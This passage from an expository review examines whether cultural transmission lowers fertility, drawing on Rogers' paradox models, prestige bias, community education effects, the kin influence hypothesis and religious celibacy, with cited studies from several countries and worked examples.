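*Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) describes a simulation of 6,400 animals on a grid, each with eight neighbors. Imitators copied a neighbor, and young animals settled next to their parents. Under many conditions imitators took over almost completely, and average fitness fell below that of a population of individual learners.

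This happened because the two types competed only where they met. An imitator at such a border could copy a neighbor who had just tested the environment, so it did better than that neighbor and its offspring took over the neighbor's place. Imitators far from any border did badly, but there were no individual learners nearby to replace them. If a mutation produced an individual learner among them, the animals around it copied its discovery without testing the environment themselves and outcompeted it. When Rendell and colleagues let fitness affect survival, the population shrank, and in some runs it died out. If young animals could settle anywhere on the grid, the result was much like Rogers's, even if they still copied only their neighbors.

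Random copying on the grid raised average fitness when individual learning carried a large fitness penalty and the environment had few possible states, so that a wrong behavior was often nearly right. Rendell and colleagues suggest pottery decoration and rug weaving as possible examples, because producing something attractive alone is hard, but a beginner can choose among many designs that other people already like.

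Whitehead and Richerson (2009), in *The evolution of conformist social learning can cause population collapse*, modeled an environment in which changes are large but rare, a pattern they call "red noise". During a long calm period, individual learners spend effort on gathering information that everyone else gets by copying, and they may disappear. If they do, nobody is left to discover what works when the environment changes, and the population can collapse. Conformist bias adds to the risk because learners who favor the majority will mostly ignore a new behavior even if someone discovers it. Collapse was less likely if individual learning took little effort, the population was large, or people preferred to copy those who were successful.

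Jones (2009) suggests in *Conformists may kill civilizations* that conformity might have contributed to the decline of the Maya of southern Mexico and the Norse settlers in Greenland. These examples illustrate the idea but do not test it, because deforestation, over-hunting and overpopulation can also end a society. Blaming conformity would require evidence that people failed to try alternatives or ignored neighbors who did.

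Copying many people at once isn't a complete safeguard either. The average of many independent opinions is often more accurate than one person's own judgment, so following the crowd makes sense. But as more people do so, fewer opinions are independent, and the crowd becomes a worse guide. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* describes this as a similar paradox and proposes that people solve it by preferring to listen to original opinions. If people also benefit from being listened to, they have a reason to form original opinions.

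### Can people tell that a norm is reducing their descendants?

Rogers' result doesn't suggest that copying is harmful on the whole, since the population at his equilibrium is no worse off than if nobody had ever imitated. His imitators also copy at random, whereas the small-family norm in the earlier example spreads because its followers are more likely to become teachers. Random copying leaves people with outdated behavior, but it doesn't favor behavior that lowers fitness. An argument that culture reduces fitness therefore needs a further premise, such as that influential people have fewer children than others.

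Critical learning could still be a defense against such a norm, even if learners miss many failures. Suppose, in the worked example, that checking doesn't itself lower fitness but catches only half of the copied behaviors that fail. A population of critical learners still has a fitness of 0.87. The advantage over individual learning disappears only if the check catches fewer than about one failure in seven. People easily detect more than that when the failure is food that makes them ill or a boat that leaks.

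Critical learning works in the models, however, because learners can see that a behavior has failed while they can still change it. By the time a woman can count her grandchildren, she is too old to have more children. Her niece could learn from her example, but would need to compare many families over three generations and know which norms each had followed. Learning from the old doesn't help much either. An old woman's survival is some evidence that her diet was safe, but people with small families also live to be old, and the young can copy them as easily as anyone else.

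People know how many children they have, but they may not judge a norm by that number. A teacher with one child, a good salary and the respect of her pupils has no obvious reason to think that anything has gone wrong. If she judges the norm by her career, it has worked. Unlike Ehn and Laland's easily satisfied learners, whose standard of success was too low, she is judging by something other than genetic fitness, so checking more carefully wouldn't change her mind.

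Rogers used a correlation to measure how closely behavior matches the environment. If copying carries no fitness penalty, this correlation is (1 − *c*)/(1 − *u*). The larger the fitness penalty of individual learning, the weaker the match. He therefore expected people's choice of foods to fit their environment better than their hunting techniques, which are hard to work out alone. Finding the best number of children by trial and error would be harder still. But Rogers warned that his model is probably a poor guide to social behavior, where the benefit of an action depends on what other people do. Family size may be such a case.

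A desire for children could alert people to norms that lower their fitness, as pain alerts them to harmful practices, without their having to count descendants. Someone who had copied a norm of childlessness might become unhappy with it at 30, while she could still have children. The desire would probably protect people better against having no children than against stopping at one or two, since one child might satisfy it.

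## Do people have small families because they copy high-status people?

The best-known cultural explanation of falling birth rates is that people copy those with high status. Prestigious careers demand long education, and the people who reach them have fewer children. A woman may notice that the doctor in the next town has a good house, two children and everyone's respect. When people admire the doctor and copy her aims and habits, fertility falls even among those who never get such a career.

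The explanation is cultural only if people outside high-status professions copy the small families of people in them. If only doctors had small families, the demands of becoming a doctor would be enough to explain it. A doctor's cleaner doesn't face those demands, so if she has two children because the doctor has two, she gives up descendants without gaining a profession. The most informative evidence is therefore about people without such careers. But the cleaner may instead be saving to send her children to medical school, in which case she is responding to the price of education, not copying anybody. This possibility is the main reason the explanation is hard to test.

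### Why people copy more than the skill they admire

*The Evolution of Prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) proposes how prestige bias evolved. The account begins with people who can already learn by imitation. Some of them hunt better than others, and learners who copy the good hunters do better than learners who copy at random, so selection favors the ability to recognize skill. To copy a skill in detail, a learner has to get close to the expert, watch him and ask questions, and the expert has no reason to allow this unless he gets something in return. Learners therefore defer to him by listening to him, running errands and taking his side in quarrels. They do this freely, whereas people submit to a bully out of fear. Later learners can then tell whom to copy by seeing who receives deference.

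Learners who copy everything about an admired person may pick up harmful habits too, as in the earlier example of the great hunter. For most of human history, the risk that this would reduce family size was probably small, because wealth and status usually helped people to reproduce. Someone who copied a respected hunter's domestic life along with his archery would, if anything, have had more children. Prestige bias could start to lower fertility only after respected people began to have small families. The explanation therefore involves some mismatch, but it differs from the earlier mismatch account, in which people have few children because they are pursuing status themselves. Prestige bias can also lead people with no hope of status to have small families.

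Prestige also concentrates influence in a few people, and Colleran points out that chance then matters more. If people in a valley take their ideas about family life from three admired women, and one of them has a single child because of an illness, others could come to see having one child as ideal.

### How schools give outsiders more influence

Admiration for outsiders has little effect on a girl who meets only her relatives. Ihara and Feldman, Kendal and colleagues, and Borenstein and colleagues built models in which education increases the influence of people outside the family.

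In Ihara and Feldman's model, described earlier, rising education gives teachers more influence and parents less. In the worked example, a norm that cut family size by 20% and doubled the chance of becoming a teacher could spread only if young people gave teachers more than one sixth of the weight. Suppose this weight is 0.1 where nobody has been to secondary school, and rises by 0.04 for every tenth of the population that has. (These numbers, like the others, are invented.) With 10% of people educated, the weight is 0.14 and the norm slowly dies out. With 50% educated, the weight is 0.3 and the norm spreads until 80% of adults hold it. The norm is no more attractive in the more educated population, but it spreads there because young people give teachers more weight.

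Kendal and colleagues modeled learning from peers in a similar way. The more parents wanted to pass on the value of education, the less peer learning was needed for a preference for contraception to take hold. The model also produced a delay between the fall in death rates and the fall in birth rates, as in the historical record, but only when average education affected how fast the preference spread. This match is weak evidence for the model, because parents might also have needed time to notice that fewer children were dying, which would produce a delay without any change in whom they learned from.

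When Borenstein and colleagues connected several groups, a group with little education could adopt the small-family preference at a level of schooling that would have been too low if the group were isolated. In the example village, 10% of people are educated and the norm is dying out. If a tenth of the teachers' influence there comes from a town where 89% of teachers hold the norm, it settles at about 17% of the villagers instead of disappearing. This could help explain why fertility decline starts in educated groups and then reaches their neighbors at lower and lower levels of economic development.

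All three models imply that a woman's family size depends partly on other people's schooling, whatever her own. Researchers can check this.

### Educated neighbors in rural Poland

Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014), in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, interviewed 1,995 women in 21 villages and one town in a farming region of Poland. The communities were close together and similar in religion, ethnicity and stage of economic development. Families were large for Europe. Women aged 45 and over had 3.8 children on average, and community averages ranged from 3.0 to 4.8.

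Colleran and colleagues measured each woman's schooling relative to her community's average, and also compared the averages between communities. A woman whose schooling was one standard deviation above her community's average had 13% fewer children. Where the community's average was one standard deviation higher, women had 18% fewer children. Predicted family size fell from 3.25 children in the least educated community to 1.64 in the most educated.

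Two women who are equally far above their neighbors in education can have very different amounts of schooling, so some of that 18% might arise only because women in educated villages are themselves better educated. Colleran and colleagues repeated the analysis using women's absolute level of schooling, and their findings held. They also found that, among women without a university-level education, those with more university-educated neighbors had fewer children. This result matters most for the copying explanation because these women had not had a long education themselves.

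Colleran and colleagues also tried to rule out a purely economic explanation. They controlled for wealth, farming, population density and involvement in the market economy, for the woman's household and, where applicable, for the community. If educated places have small families because parents there compete harder over their children's prospects, the most educated women should respond most strongly to educated neighbors. They found no sign of this, although with only 22 communities they could have missed a moderate difference. Family sizes were also more alike in educated communities, even where women's schooling varied widely.

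The women's social networks also changed, but not quite as the models assume. Women in more educated communities had better-educated friends, but they had no more friends than women elsewhere, and no larger share of their friends were peers or non-relatives. Almost half of the people the women named lived outside the community, so ideas about family size could also have spread between villages.

All this supports the claim that women learn about family size from the people around them, but it is much weaker evidence that they copy high-status people in particular. Where many women are educated, many families are small, so a woman who copied a neighbor at random would also tend to have a small family. Colleran and colleagues say that the copying could be prestige-biased, conformist or random. The timing is also uncertain, because the interviews took place in 2009 and 2010, long after the older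 women had finished having children. Their neighbors may have been less educated when those women were deciding how many children to have.

Colleran and Mace (2015), in *Social network- and community-level influences on contraceptive use*, returned to the same 22 communities and distinguished using any contraception from using "artificial" methods, which were more taboo. The distinction is useful because a woman could learn from an educated friend that two children are enough and from a devout aunt that she shouldn't take the pill. Colleran's review counts both Polish studies as showing strong effects of the kind cultural transmission would produce, but adds that such effects have been harder to find in places where fertility has only begun to fall.

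### The first users of contraception in four Ethiopian villages

In *Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception in Rural Ethiopia*, Alvergne, Gibson and colleagues (2011) studied modern contraception as it began to spread in the Arsi zone of southern Ethiopia. Fewer than 1% of women there had used a modern method before 1998, and by 2008 almost 19% had. The researchers worked out when each of 936 women first used one, and asked the women and their husbands to name up to five close friends of the same sex.

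Friends may behave alike without copying each other, because people often choose friends who are like them. A woman who already wants contraception, for example, may seek out friends who can tell her about it. Several earlier studies made this problem worse by asking women whom they talked to about contraception, which produced a list of users. Alvergne and colleagues instead asked about ordinary friendships and tested whether friends' use of contraception up to one year predicted a woman's first use the following year. To look for prestige bias, they repeated the analysis giving more weight to friends who were popular, educated or wealthy.

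Friends had almost no effect on whether a woman started using contraception, whether or not they were prestigious. Of the 176 women who had used it, 86% started when none of their friends had. Popular women were no more likely than others to use it. A woman's own circumstances predicted much more. Each living child raised her odds of starting in a given year by 43%, and having been to school roughly doubled them. Friends' use mattered somewhat more to women who already had many children. Alvergne and colleagues interpret this as women looking for information about something they already had a reason to want.

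The result counts against imitation among close friends, but women could still have copied prestigious people who were not close friends. Half of the women's friends lived in the same compound, and many were in-laws. The list of friends would rarely have included a nurse or schoolteacher whom everyone admired, and teachers may partly explain why educated women were quicker to start using contraception. A statistical model that added the distance to the nearest user fitted the data nearly as well as the best model, so neighbors may also have had a small effect.

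Prestige bias also should not have spread contraception in these villages, because they offered few chances of education and no jobs outside farming, so having fewer children didn't help anyone gain status. If women copied respected people there, they were probably copying large families. Alvergne and colleagues suggest that prestige bias slows the early spread of low fertility and might speed it up only later, when careers are available. This is a sensible reading of the theory, and it fits the results from both Ethiopia and Poland. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers who find no prestige bias can always conclude that they came too early. To prevent this, they would have to measure how many children the most respected people have before testing whether others copy them.

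The Ethiopian findings don't support a simple economic explanation either. Women had 3.7 children on average when they first used contraception, and wealth made no difference. According to *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, a review of research on contraceptive use, contraception did not improve child survival in this population. In rural Gambia, women used it to recover between births so that they could have more children later, so contraceptive use is a poor proxy for a small-family norm.

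### Comparing the explanations in Bangladesh

Shenk, Towner and colleagues (2013), in *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models*, compared three kinds of explanation for smaller families in the same population. People might have fewer children because fewer children die, because raising and educating each child has become more expensive and more rewarding, or because they have learned a small-family norm. A news report by Haq describes this norm as spreading from elites to the rest of society, which is close to the idea that people copy those of high status. The data came from detailed interviews with 799 women in rural Matlab who, Live Science reported, were aged 20 to 64 and had been married for at least five years.

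Shenk and colleagues built statistical models from each explanation's variables and compared how well they accounted for family size. The economic variables best accounted for both the number of children born and the number who survived. Combining the explanations also worked better than simply comparing them as rivals would suggest.

This is the most direct evidence against the copying explanation, but it depends on which variables are assigned to which explanation. Shenk, in a statement published by Medical News Today, listed higher educational attainment among the improvements in economic development, while Live Science listed the education of women among the cultural factors. In the models of Ihara and Feldman and of Kendal and colleagues, education affects family size by changing whom people learn from. A study that counts schooling as economic therefore attributes to economics any effect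 of what women learn from teachers and classmates. Colleran and colleagues similarly object that measures such as exposure to mass media may miss what people learn from others face to face. A survey about radio and television could detect little of the influence of a woman's neighbors, even if their norms matter a great deal.

Comparing women within one district also can't fully explain why the national average fell. *Geographic disparities and determinants of fertility outcomes in Bangladesh* reports that fertility fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1975 to 3.3 by 1999–2000, and attributes the decline largely to a family planning program that began in the 1960s, when the country had seen little economic development. If the program persuaded every woman in Matlab to have three fewer children, the differences in family size between them might still correlate with schooling and income. The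 survey would then correctly find that economic variables explain those differences, even though the program had caused most of the fall.

A campaign for smaller families is a cultural influence, but it need not involve copying the elite. In a summary by the American Economic Association, De Silva and Tenreyro describe campaigns that told people it was easier to provide for a small family and that their lives would be better for it. When they added the campaigns' effect on social norms to an economic model, fertility in the model fell faster and further. Because the message was about the cost of children, people who followed it were both learning from others and responding to costs.

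### Small families on Brazilian television

Television can change whom people see without changing what it costs them to raise a child. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) uses the spread of the Rede Globo network across Brazil. Globo's serials were hugely popular, and the families in them were much smaller than real Brazilian families. Because the signal reached different areas at different times, the paper compares fertility in areas that had it with fertility in areas that did not yet. Women in the covered areas had fewer children, and the difference was largest among poorer women.

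The effect of the television serials looks more like copying than anything in the Polish or Bangladeshi data, because the serials did not give poor viewers careers or raise school fees. Television may still have arrived at the same time as other changes, and the effect may not have depended on the characters' glamour. Viewers who saw small families every evening might have concluded that small families were normal, which would be conformist learning. To isolate the effect of prestige, a broadcaster would have to give small families to the popular characters in some areas and to the unpopular ones in others.

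### Do small families gain descendants later in Sweden?

If small families eventually produced more descendants, copying them would not lower genetic fitness. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* by tracing 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants up to the end of 2009.

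Small families brought social advantages. People who grew up with at most one sibling had better school marks, more education and higher incomes than people from families with seven or more children. The benefit was larger in families that already had high status, and some of it was still present among the parents' great-grandchildren.

Having a small family did not lead to more descendants. People from large families were more likely to die young, but on average they had at least as many children as people from small ones. Goodman and colleagues also found no intermediate family size that maximized the number of later descendants. Across the whole range, people with more children had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. People had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have left the most descendants.

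Some of the descendants were still young in 2009, so Goodman and colleagues also estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, and weighted that number by relatedness. A grandchild expected to have 1.6 more children adds 0.25 × 1.6, or 0.4. The sum over all descendants is a person's estimated long-term fitness. This estimate had a correlation of 0.84 with the person's number of children and 0.97 with their number of grandchildren. Counting children therefore gives a fairly good estimate of genetic fitness in a population like this one.

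These are comparisons between different people, and parents who were healthier or more happily married may have had both more children and children who did better. Sweden also has a strong welfare state, so its data can't show how small families would fare in a severe crisis. Even so, there is no sign after almost a century that having a small family led to more descendants, so a hidden genetic benefit looks unlikely here.

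The same records cast doubt on the copying explanation's assumption that high-status people have smaller families. People born to high-status parents had slightly more children than people born to unskilled workers, largely because men from low-status families more often remained childless. They did start having children later, at 27.2 years on average, compared with 25.8. Swedes who copied them would therefore have had children later, but not necessarily fewer. Status here means the parents' occupation, however, and the pattern may have been different for women with demanding careers of their own.

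### Who are the elites, and why do they have fewer children?

Most of the cultural models assume that high-status people already have small families, which Colleran considers reasonable in a model of how low fertility spreads. The usual explanation of why high-status people began having fewer children is competition for careers, which is an economic explanation. The copying explanation therefore relies on economics for its first step, and adds a reason why people who don't face that competition have small families too.

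How copying high-status people affects fertility also depends on whom the learner regards as high-status. Some behavioral ecologists suspect that richer people have more children than poorer people within each social class, even though the higher classes have fewer children overall. Suppose that poorer farmers have three children and richer farmers four, while poorer professionals have one and richer professionals two. A farmer's daughter will want four children if she copies the most successful farmer she knows, but two if she copies a successful lawyer. Prestige bias lowers her fertility only if she copies someone outside her own class, so researchers testing this explanation have to find out whom learners admire.

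### Copying and costs

A cleaner who has two children might be imitating a doctor who has a small family. Or she might have considered school fees and wages and decided that she could give only two children a decent start in life. The Swedish data suggest that she would be right that a small family benefits the children. In either case, the doctor's family could have influenced her, as an example to imitate or as evidence that having few children has advantages.

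Behavioral ecologists can therefore accept that people learn from others and still hold that costs and benefits determine what they do. In their view, social learning is only how people arrive at a good response to their circumstances. Cultural evolutionists reply that people also learn from others what a child costs. A mother who believes that every child needs private tutoring probably got the idea from other mothers. Whether she is responding to her circumstances depends on whether that belief is true.

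Researchers could test this by measuring whether parents' beliefs about tutoring track its real effects on earnings. If they do, the economic explanation probably accounts for most of the fall in family size. Copying becomes a more likely explanation if the beliefs spread from admired families to places where tutoring brings no benefit, and family size falls there too.

Researchers could also look for places where the two explanations make different predictions. If a village's most respected family has six children while the cost of schooling is rising, parents who respond to costs should have fewer children, but parents who copy the respected family should not. The Polish and Brazilian studies make it fairly likely that people without careers learn from others to want small families. Studying such a village would help show whether the status of those others matters.

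## Do families shrink when people lose contact with relatives?

Small families may have spread because people copied teachers and other respected professionals. In 2005 the psychologist Lesley Newson and colleagues objected that this doesn't explain why people began to admire teachers, as Stulp and Barrett (2021) report in *Do Data from Large Personal Networks Support Cultural Evolutionary Ideas about Kin and Fertility?* Newson's group proposed the kin influence hypothesis, which starts with a change in whom people talk to.

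A woman's relatives gain inclusive fitness when she raises children, but her colleagues don't. Natural selection may therefore have left people inclined to speak a little more favorably of childbearing to relatives than to anyone else. Where most conversations are between relatives, this helps keep families large. When railways, schools and distant jobs lead people to spend more of their time with classmates and colleagues, they hear less encouragement to have children. Colleagues only have to favor childbearing less than relatives do for the norm to drift toward smaller families over time.

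A norm can limit family size without mentioning it. Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006), in *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, give the example of a belief that every child needs a bedroom. A couple who believe this and can afford only three bedrooms will stop at two children. Unlike a colleague, a grandmother who would like a third grandchild has a reason to question the belief.

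The hypothesis also suggests why natural selection left people open to others' views on how many children to have. Women in most societies give birth every 2.5 to 3.5 years, compared with every four to five years for chimpanzees, so they have several dependent children at once and need help. A mother who took more than her share of the group's help could lose it. Following the group's view of when to have children was therefore useful, and fairly safe while the group included many relatives. On this account, people didn't need a special filter for others' views until strangers replaced the relatives, so the hypothesis combines mismatch with cultural transmission.

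### How a slight bias could change a norm

Newson and colleagues built a model in which each young person learns from one parent and one unrelated adult. Let *L* be the share of people who hold a large-family norm, and *a* the weight that young people give to parents. Parents who hold a small-family norm sometimes pass on the large-family norm anyway, with probability *b*. Unrelated adults who hold the large-family norm sometimes pass on the small-family one. If they do so with the same probability, the share in the next generation is

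*L*′ = *L* + *ab*(1 − *L*) − (1 − *a*)*bL*

The share stops changing when *L* equals *a*. The size of the bias affects how quickly the norm changes, but not where it ends up.

Suppose that young people give parents a weight of 0.9, so that 90% of people hold the large-family norm, and that schools and railways then reduce this weight to 0.3. With a bias of only 5%, the share falls to 87% after one generation, to 70% after eight, and eventually to 30%. Without any bias it would have stayed at 90%. (These numbers are invented.)

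This calculation leaves out the fact that people with the large-family norm have more children. Newson and colleagues include this difference in their full model, and it can easily outweigh a slight bias. If people with the large-family norm have five children for every four that others have, the large-family norm settles at about 86% instead of 30%. They point out that a small-family norm may have a separate advantage among non-relatives, which would weaken or reverse this effect. That advantage could come from prestige, if the norm helps people to become teachers. A slight bias in advice could therefore contribute to a large fall in fertility, but it probably couldn't produce one alone.

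### Advice or childcare?

Paul Turke had already proposed in 1989 that families shrink when people lose contact with relatives, but he attributed this to the loss of help with childcare. In his account, people have no strong desire to conceive, but once they have children they badly want them to do well. They have also evolved to judge how many helpers they can count on. A couple who live far from their relatives feel short of help even if they are rich, so they have few children and invest heavily in each.

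In Turke's account, couples have small families in response to their own circumstances, and nobody has to teach them a norm. The two accounts make different predictions about a grandmother who lives 300 miles away and phones every day. She can encourage her daughter to have a child but can't collect the child from school, so she should raise her daughter's fertility only if advice matters. Only if childcare matters should a good nursery raise fertility. Women who still live next door to their mothers should go on having large families if family size depends on childcare. If norms have drifted, these women's families should shrink too, because they share those norms with everyone else.

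### An experiment on advice to daughters and friends

The 2006 paper, a draft of an article that Newson and colleagues published in 2007, also describes an experiment on whether people judge a relative's choices differently from a friend's. The researchers recruited 379 women, most of them British, largely through the internet. Each read a story in which a childless woman called Nicola asks an older woman, Barbara, whether to have a baby. Barbara was Nicola's mother in half of the stories and a close friend in the others. The participants wrote Barbara's reply and then gave their own opinion.

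Even a mother who cares about her descendants shouldn't always want her daughter to have a baby, because a badly timed birth can spoil the daughter's later chances. Newson and colleagues therefore predicted that participants playing Nicola's mother would be more in favor of her having a baby than those playing her friend when Nicola was well placed to raise a child, and less in favor when she was not.

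The participants' own opinions fitted this prediction. When Nicola was happily married and financially comfortable, those who had played her mother had about twice the odds of favoring pregnancy. When her husband was dying and she wanted to have his child, they had less than a third of the odds. The difference between the two situations was statistically significant, but the doubling alone was not. This weakens the support for the hypothesis, which depends on relatives being more encouraging in ordinary, comfortable circumstances.

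The participants' role also made no clear difference to the replies they wrote. Newson and colleagues suggest that people reveal their beliefs to friends and family gradually. That is plausible, but other people can learn only from what someone says or does. Imagining oneself as a mother may also make a daughter's hardship more vivid, so a participant could advise against raising a child as a widow because she pities Nicola, without thinking about grandchildren.

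Existing norms had a much larger effect than kinship. When Nicola was single and planned to raise a child without a father, the odds of a "yes" reply were a tenth of those in the story about the dying husband. Barbara's relationship to her made no detectable difference. There could still be a slight bias, but researchers would need large samples to detect it.

### Births among British women

If relatives encourage childbearing, women who are close to their relatives should be more likely to have children. Mathews and Sear (2013), in *Does the kin orientation of a British woman's social network influence her entry into motherhood?*, tested this with survey data on 1,590 childless women aged 16 to 40. Each woman named her three closest friends outside the household, who could include relatives. Women had a first child between 9 and 27 months later in 5% of cases where they named no relatives,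 10% where they named one, and 15% where they named two or three.

Much of this difference reflected whom the women lived with, since those living with a partner were far more likely to have a child. After Mathews and Sear controlled for household members, parents' occupations, number of siblings and other factors, each relative among the three friends still raised the chance of a first birth by 21%. How often a woman was in touch with her closest friends overall had no clear effect, so sociability doesn't seem to explain the result. But the study measured when women had a first child, and some may have started earlier without having more children in the end.

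A childless woman may expect help with childcare, but she isn't yet receiving it. Mathews and Sear (2013), in *Family and Fertility*, used the same survey to compare the effects of childcare and contact with relatives among 594 mothers of one child, who had 242 second births. Childcare from a relative while the mother was at work raised the odds of a second birth by 55%, compared with using no childcare. Formal childcare, such as a nursery or childminder, raised the odds by 54%. Each close relative whom the mother contacted most days raised them by 23%, though this estimate was only marginally significant once the analysis included childcare. These results favor Turke's emphasis on practical help, and suggest that the helper need not be a relative.

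Both studies also looked at how far away the relatives lived. For each kind of close relative, the table compares women who had one among their three closest friends with women who had none.

| Close relative outside the household | Change in risk of a first birth | Change in odds of a second birth |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 miles away | +24% | +33% |
| Within 50 miles, not in touch most days | +14% | −5% |
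| Within 50 miles, in touch most days | +48% | +29% |

Only the 48% increase was statistically significant. Mathews and Sear see it as a sign that communication matters, because relatives who live nearby could babysit even if they are seldom in touch. But relatives who live nearby and are in touch most days are also the most likely to babysit. Data on relatives who live far away and are in touch every day, such as a grandmother who phones daily, would help distinguish the effect of communication from that of babysitting. Such relatives were rare, appearing only 19 times in the data on second births, too few to analyze separately.

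Cause and effect could also run the other way. Parents often see more of their relatives after a birth, and a woman who is planning a baby may grow closer to her mother. Studying childless women rules out the first possibility for first births, and the nine-month gap excludes women who were already pregnant at the interview. Planning is harder to exclude. Mathews and Sear consider it unlikely to explain much, because women could conceive up to 18 months after the interview and few seem to plan so far ahead. But many of the women who conceived must have done so sooner.

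Personality is a more serious problem. Some women may enjoy family life more than others, and so both stay close to their relatives and want children. Mathews and Sear say this would still show that family is important to childbearing. But it wouldn't show that losing contact with relatives causes people to have fewer children, as both Newson's and Turke's accounts require.

### Pressure and childcare in Dutch networks

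Stulp and Barrett asked women more directly what they heard from relatives and friends. In 2018 they had 706 Dutch women aged about 18 to 40 each list 25 people they had been in contact with in the past year. On average, seven were blood relatives, and two or three were partners or in-laws.

The women felt slightly more pressure to have children from their parents than from their friends, averaging 4.21 and 3.97 on a seven-point scale. 53% felt at least some pressure from parents, compared with 46% from friends. Women who felt pressure from one group usually felt it from the other too. Having more relatives in the network made almost no difference. A woman would have needed more than 20 additional relatives for the pressure from her parents to rise by one point.

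Stulp and Barrett conclude that their data give little support to the idea that relatives and friends send different messages about having children. That seems a little harsh, since Newson and colleagues predicted only a slight difference. But the finding limits how much the hypothesis can explain. If friends press women to have children almost as much as parents do, replacing parents with friends should change the norm very slowly.

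Women also said they could talk about having children with 41% of their friends but only 26% of their blood relatives. Newson and colleagues had earlier cited a similar pattern from Mozambique, where people were more likely to discuss limiting family size with friends than with relatives. This fits the first part of the hypothesis, that friends do much to shape the norm. Relatives may therefore have little influence on a woman's decision even when she has many of them.

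The results for childcare were much clearer. Women could ask 54% of their blood relatives for help, compared with 37% of their friends and 7% of other non-relatives. So relatives differ from friends more in the help they offer than in the pressure they apply. The study can't show whether either led to more births, because it didn't follow the women to see who had a child. Asking about "pressure" may also have missed gentler encouragement, such as a sister's obvious delight in her baby.

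### When relatives want different things

In *Family and fertility*, Sear (2017) reviews studies from many countries and finds that relatives are often associated with higher fertility in poor and middle-income populations, but results from rich ones are mixed. The effects are usually small compared with those of education.

The best evidence for the childcare account comes from Indonesia, where Snopkowski and Sear followed families over time and recorded financial and household help. Women whose parents or parents-in-law lived nearby were more likely to have another child, but only if those relatives gave help. Shared genes or a shared environment are therefore less likely explanations, since their effects should not depend on whether relatives help. However, the help included more than childcare, and relatives who help may also give more advice.

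Across eight European countries, women who lived with their parents had their first child later and had fewer children overall. Sear suspects that many of these women lived at home because they or their parents needed support. In Britain, women who received money from their parents or parents-in-law were less likely to have a second child. Because relatives often help those who are struggling, a simple comparison of women with and without help can hide the benefit of that help or make it appear to lower fertility.

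Relatives may also disagree about whether a woman should have a child. A mother of 40 who still has young children may prefer her eldest daughter to stay at home and look after them, because another child of her own would add twice as much to her inclusive fitness as a grandchild. Sear reports some evidence of such conflict from several poor populations and from Britain, where girls tend to become mothers later if their parents are present during childhood. But parents may have other reasons to want a delay, such as letting a daughter finish school, and a delay need not mean fewer children.

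A husband's parents often have more influence on births than the wife's own. In Thailand, women who lived with their husband's relatives had more children, but women who lived with their own relatives did not. This was partly because women living with their husband's relatives married younger and started using contraception later. One proposed explanation is that a husband's parents worry less about how repeated pregnancies affect his wife's health because she is not their genetic relative. But her illness would also harm their interests, at least where marriages last, and Sear regards the difference as unexplained. The number of relatives in a woman's network is a poor measure of the encouragement she receives to have children, because a model that treats all relatives as a single source of encouragement leaves out these differences.

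### Does the timing fit the historical fall in fertility?

Both accounts require people to have lost contact with relatives before or while birth rates fell. Newson and colleagues cite studies in which people with wider social networks were the first to limit the size of their families. Stulp and Barrett also describe later research by Colleran in Poland. Women who were more involved in the market economy had networks in which relatives had fewer ties to one another. But in the earlier Polish study, women in educated communities had fewer children even though non-relatives made up no larger a share of their friends, so losing contact with relatives can't explain that difference.

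Many researchers have assumed that parents and children in Western Europe lived largely independently of other relatives for centuries, though Sear notes that others now dispute this. If the assumption is right, contact with relatives weakened long before birth rates fell, and the delay needs explaining. Even today, relatives and in-laws make up almost 40% of Dutch women's networks, so contact has not disappeared from countries with small families.

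The kin influence hypothesis also has trouble explaining how fast fertility fell. In Bangladesh, fertility almost halved in about 25 years, but in the example above, a 5% bias moves only three people in a hundred away from the large-family norm in that time. Adults may revise their views many times during their lives, which would change norms much faster than in a model where each person learns once. But nobody has measured how often adults do this or how large the bias is in real conversations, and without those measurements the model could fit almost any pace of decline.

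Turke's account can more easily explain the speed of the fall in births, because couples can respond as soon as their helpers move away. But for it to be right, those helpers must have moved away, or become much less willing to help, within the same 25 years. To test either account, researchers would need to know how women's contact with relatives changed just before and during the fall in births. The British and Dutch surveys can't show this, because they began long after small families had become normal in both countries.

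## Why does religious celibacy persist?

Small families became common too recently to show whether culture can lower genetic fitness for long, so older customs, such as lifelong religious celibacy, are better evidence. Christianity, Buddhism, Hinduism, Jainism and Sufi Islam have had people who gave up sex and marriage for life. The Christian church's first written law on abstinence for priests dates from 305 CE, according to *Altruistic Celibacy, Kin-Cue Manipulation, and the Development of Religious Institutions* (Qirko, 2004). A celibate person has no children, so celibacy lowers inclusive fitness unless it helps relatives reproduce enough to make up for it.

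Researchers disagree about whether a celibate person's relatives gain enough to offset the children that person doesn't have. Some explain celibacy by how religious orders recruit and keep members and win the trust of lay people. Others think parents make a son a monk because it leaves them with at least as many grandchildren as they would otherwise have.

### Recruits from other people's families

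A celibate order lasts as long as recruits replace the members who die or leave, and those recruits can be anyone's children. Suppose an order has 100 members and loses 4% each year. It needs four recruits a year to stay the same size. With two, it would shrink toward 50 members, since 4% of 50 is two. With none, it would lose half its members in 17 years.

In a district where 400 children come of age each year, a large religion can easily recruit four of them to be celibate. The other 99% can have families and teach their children that monks deserve respect. Parents can thus pass on approval of celibacy without being celibate themselves. In 1958 the Chinese government closed the monasteries in a Tibetan county of Gansu province. *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2022) reports that monastic life revived when the monasteries reopened about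 twenty years later. Lay people had evidently continued to believe in it while the monasteries were closed.

The Shakers, a celibate sect, failed to recruit enough followers. They expected all their members to be celibate, so they had no married believers to raise children in the faith. Their failure fits this account but is weak evidence for it, because any celibate group shrinks if it loses more people than it gains. Comparing them with Buddhism and Catholicism is more informative. It suggests that celibacy lasts longer when a religion requires it of only a minority and its other members have children, although a single failed sect can't establish this.

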